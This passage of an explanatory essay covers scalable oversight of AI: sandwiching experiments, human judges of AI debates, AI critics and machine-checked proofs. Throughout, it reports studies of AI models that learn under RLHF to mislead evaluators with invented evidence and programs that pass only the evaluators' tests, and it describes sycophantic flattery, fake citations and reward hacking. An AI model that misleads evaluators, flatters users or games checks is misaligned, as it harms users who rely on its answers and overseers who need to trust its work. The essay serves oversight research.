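This argument supports a real hearing much more than a token one. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher they cite, thought adjudication is distinctive because it gives people the chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Someone whose letter goes unread, or whose reviewer can't change the result, hasn't had that chance, however fair the procedure looks.

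## Can non-experts review an AI that knows more than they do?

The reviewers described so far could usually check something for themselves, such as a route on a map, a chat log or a letter from a car lender. Someone reviewing a capable AI's answer may have nothing they can check. Suppose a person without medical training asks an AI whether two medicines are safe together. The AI answers yes and adds a page about how the liver breaks them down. The person can tell whether the page is clear and consistent, but not whether it is true.

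The reader's opinion still matters, because the reader may take both medicines and the developer may use the reader's rating to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare an AI's answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the AI to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people can't tell true answers from convincing false ones, the training rewards both.

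Scalable oversight is the search for ways judges can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues want methods that keep working after AI reaches roughly human ability, including when it is trying to mislead its supervisors.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can't test whether a method of supervising an AI works if nobody can check the AI's answers. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and experts then grade the results. Bowman and colleagues imagine people without medical training trying to get sound medical advice from an AI. The participants may question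 the AI however they like but may not consult a doctor or a textbook, and doctors grade the advice at the end.

Their own, simpler experiment used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so it needed no experts. Some were specialised exam questions, and others were about a story of some 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

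These results come from very few people. Each set of questions had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one in each group, who had outscored the assistant without help. This fit the design, which requires people who know less than the AI.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants therefore don't seem to have succeeded by questioning the assistant at length. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

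A person who answers the questions they know and copies the assistant on the rest can produce a gain of the size Bowman and colleagues found. Suppose the assistant is right about 65% of the questions, and the person knows 30% of the answers for certain. If the assistant is also right about 65% of the other questions, the person scores 30 + 0.65 × 70 = 75.5%. This is about 10 points better than the assistant, although the person has learned nothing about when to trust it. The gain disappears if a newer assistant gets right everything the person knows.

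The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for questions about stories, where participants could look for evidence in the text. But the explanation is still a reason to test people on subjects they know nothing about.

### Questions outside people's knowledge

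Recchia and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, 192 online workers each answered four questions, with two possible answers each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew it was right most of the time but not always. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

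Before questioning the AI, half the participants also read two arguments it had written, one for each possible answer. The arguments were meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the AI | 55% |
| People after talking to the AI | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and talking to the AI | 73% |
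| The AI alone | 75% |

Talking to the AI helped people a lot, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. The AI was wrong on one question per person, and people got 72 of those 192 questions right, a hit rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 18% of the other questions wrong, where the AI was right, which is their false alarm rate. When a system is wrong a quarter of the time, review reduces errors only if the hit rate is more than three times the false alarm rate, and here it was about twice as high.

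Even the 38% figure overstates how well participants could correct the AI. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had nothing to correct. In 40, the participant caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its answers to different questions. The other 12 mostly involved slips or luck.

Seeing both arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but it made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong and less inclined to move towards its answer in general. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison limited to the AI's mistakes, so that comparison needs to be repeated in another study. It is still one of the few signs that a simple change to the screen can help people notice errors.

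The second test gave people internet access and much more time. The 106 participants, paid freelancers in Britain, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger model that was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

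People given a list of suggested questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert to anything useful, which may be why the list didn't help.

After their research, people became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Confidence rose more when the AI was right, so the research had some value, but it often made people more confident in answers they should have doubted.

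A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so checking only some of them can easily mislead a non-expert. Suppose an AI gives five reasons for a wrong answer, and four of them are true. A reviewer who checks two at random has a 60% chance of finding that both are true, and may then trust the answer more. It is better to check the claim that would overturn the answer if it were false, but identifying that claim may take knowledge the reviewer lacks.

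Ten more people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers, and they were right 73% of the time on average. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 participants who saw the answers. Two got about 90% and 88%, better than all 106, while two others got 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may pull people's scores towards the AI's, helping the worst researchers and holding back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure.

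Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of 2026. A current model would probably get many more of these questions right, so reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more chances to wrongly reject a correct answer. It would also contradict itself less, and contradictions were the participants' best clue. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong about something.

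Cross-examination can also mislead a reviewer because an AI may back down from a correct answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, although the question contains no new information. A reviewer who treats every changed answer as a correction will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

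### Two AIs argue and a person judges

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. In the medical example, one AI argues that the two medicines are safe together. The other replies that the first medicine stops the body from clearing the second, and quotes a warning from the leaflet in the box. The first AI then has to respond to that warning. The judge only has to decide whether the leaflet contains the warning and whether it applies, without understanding the whole page about the liver.

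The debate proposal depends on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the debater with the right answer has an advantage, and training AI systems to win debates should make them more honest. Otherwise, the same training makes them better at rhetoric. For instance, a dishonest debater might build an argument so long and tangled that the opponent can't point to the mistake.

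*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early results with human judges, which were mixed. In 2022, one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, debate did help when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. People judged better after a debate than after a "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a 2024 study that trained AI debaters only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were right. Their debates still helped both human and AI judges find the correct answers.

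Consultancy is easy to beat, however, because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%. A real AI usually gives the answer it considers most likely, so believing it works much better. If it is right 90% of the time, a debate that raises judges' accuracy to 80% beats consultancy but is worse than believing the AI. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method of this kind, with human judges and a modern AI, had done better than letting the AI argue for its own answer.

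Debate also has to work on people who already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs did better, at 78.5%.

The study by Carro and colleagues was larger, with 507 online participants in five experiments, and its debaters were more capable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

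| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single AI that argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and Carro and colleagues see it as support for using debate to supervise advanced AI. But the judges started below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their score would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the actual gain. Judging by the percentages, this group had about 90 people, so the margin of error around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, and it is unclear whether they did better than chance. The final gap of about nine points between debate and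 consultancy could also be due to luck.

Voting improved results, as expected from the jury theorem. Discussion did not. Members of one set of groups were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Talking to two AI models instead of other people raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

The judges' confidence was more useful. People rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher in 28% of judgements, and 75% of those were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but it would still need the expert for most cases.

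AI judges didn't benefit reliably from the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both were much more accurate than people even before the debate, because their training data probably included the facts. On questions like these, a human judge's advantage would have to come from independence from the AI rather than knowledge.

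*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested AI judges and debaters of varying ability. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters didn't fool judges more often. But Recchia and colleagues note that the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may just have known more of the answers. Human judges, unlike AI judges, also don't become more capable with each new model release.

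### Does training on approval teach an AI to mislead?

A judge who makes a mistake in an experiment loses a few points, but when an AI is trained on people's judgements, it learns from their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then compared people's judgements of the models' work before and after the training.

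The evaluators had relevant skills but little time. For the stories, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to check an answer and the argument for it against a long text. For the programs, 10 computing or electronics students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
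|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programs, the evaluators' hit rate fell from about 70% to 52%. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved.

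The trained models had become better at hiding mistakes. In answers about stories, they invented more believable evidence and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Their programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

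Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for human raters, did not receive the stories. The training could therefore make the AI's answers more convincing, but had little chance of making them more accurate.

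When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave the full stories to both that model and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. This reversed the original result for one of the three set-ups. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluation. The programming set-up had similar but milder faults, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

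In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read long documents. The second point is reasonable as a description of scalable oversight, where the judge by definition can't check everything. But the original paper did not disclose that its models had so little information, and many readers took it as evidence about normal training.

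Both sides' results are compatible with the view that training on a judge's approval works well when the judge can check the answer and poorly otherwise. That view may be too simple, because when Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as predicted approval rose. The human evaluators in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers, so the remaining doubt is about how often ordinary training produces a model that leads evaluators to do this.

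Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already caused problems in real products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model praised this as something powerful instead of questioning it. A non-expert could easily see that fault, but would find it much harder to spot a false statement about the liver in a polite, well-organised answer.

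Citations are an intermediate case, because anybody can look one up but few people do. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced only if they check, and that collecting people's preferences usually skips this laborious step. If raters opened even one randomly chosen link per answer, inventing sources would be riskier for the AI. When three of an answer's ten citations are fake, a single check would find a fake 30% of the time.

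Debate might also make AI training safer. Carro and colleagues say their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), provides the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, in which an AI gets high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. In the study, one AI proposed a solution, another criticised it, the first replied, and a third judged. No people took part, so the study doesn't show that the method would work with human judges. Carro and colleagues also cite research in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge.

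### Giving the reviewer less to check

A developer can look for smaller questions that people can answer, instead of making them better judges of a whole answer. One way is to divide the answer into steps. A reader who can't assess the page about the two medicines may be able to check, for example, whether the leaflet names the second medicine or whether the patient's dose is above a stated limit.

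Checking an answer step by step creates more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the reviewer from the fraud example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly objects 5% of the time, has the same rates on each step. This reviewer would object to at least one step in 64% of correct 20-step answers. If five such reviewers voted independently on every step and the majority decided, they would wrongly reject only about 2% of these answers, but each answer would take 100 judgements.

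Checking an answer step by step also misses mistakes that aren't in any single step. For example, every statement about a patient's medicines might be true while the answer leaves out the patient's kidney disease. Recchia and colleagues had one AI split answers into single facts, check each against web searches and combine the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the original question directly.

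People can also review a description of what the AI will make. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who want software but can't program. The AI writes a document setting out what the software should do, and the aim is for a non-expert to guide it to a document nearly as good as one guided by an expert. A shop owner can recognise that a booking system should not let two customers reserve the same table. Someone still has to test whether the finished program prevents this, because the document only describes what the program should do.

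### AI critics

A critic is an AI that looks for mistakes in another AI's answer and explains them to the reviewer. It may find errors that a person would miss, but the person still has to decide whether each criticism is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 45 of them and to 190 of the 950 correct ones. Only 19% of its objections are justified. The critic is still useful because the reviewer has 235 answers to examine instead of 1,000, and a larger share of them are wrong. Like appeals, the critic selects which cases get reviewed, so the reviewer never sees the five wrong answers it misses.

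A critic's objection helps the reviewer most when it is easy to verify. If the critic says a program crashes when the customer's name is blank, the reviewer can test that in a few seconds. Checking an objection that an argument overlooks how an enzyme behaves in older patients takes as much medical knowledge as checking the original answer.

The critic also has to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied critics and debates with weak AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An advanced critic would usually meet that condition with a non-expert judge, but the judge might not recognise a good criticism. If developers train the critic on reviewers' approval, it may learn to make convincing objections instead of correct ones.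 A critic built from the same model as the AI it checks may also share its misconceptions.

Tests of critics and similar aids may be too easy. Wen and colleagues note that most don't include subtle, misleading errors, and *FindTheFlaws* argues that tasks such as school arithmetic don't represent the problems people will need help with. A critic that catches careless mistakes may do worse once the AI's training has removed the mistakes that people notice.

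### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers the largest reduction in what a person has to check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. If it accepts a 10,000-line proof written by an AI, the conclusion follows even if nobody has read the proof, the reviewer wouldn't understand it, and the AI is persuasive or dishonest. The reviewer only needs to check that the AI proved the right statement and added no assumptions of its own.

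The same method works for software, if someone can state exactly what the program should do. Suppose a lender wants a program that sorts applicants by score, and the AI proves that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, since an empty list is never out of order. The statement also has to require that every applicant appears exactly once.

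Many non-experts could see the gap if somebody pointed it out in plain English, but the proof assistant checks a statement in a formal language that most people can't read. If the AI translates the statement for them, they have to trust the translation, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Reviewers can reduce this risk by asking about specific cases, such as whether the statement allows an empty list, and running them through the proof assistant instead of accepting the AI's answer.

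A proof also can't show that the facts given to the software are true or that its rule is fair. A bank could prove that its program approves everyone whose recorded debt payments are below 35% of income. The proof would be valid, but the program would still refuse Nadia because the bank's records include a car loan she has already repaid.
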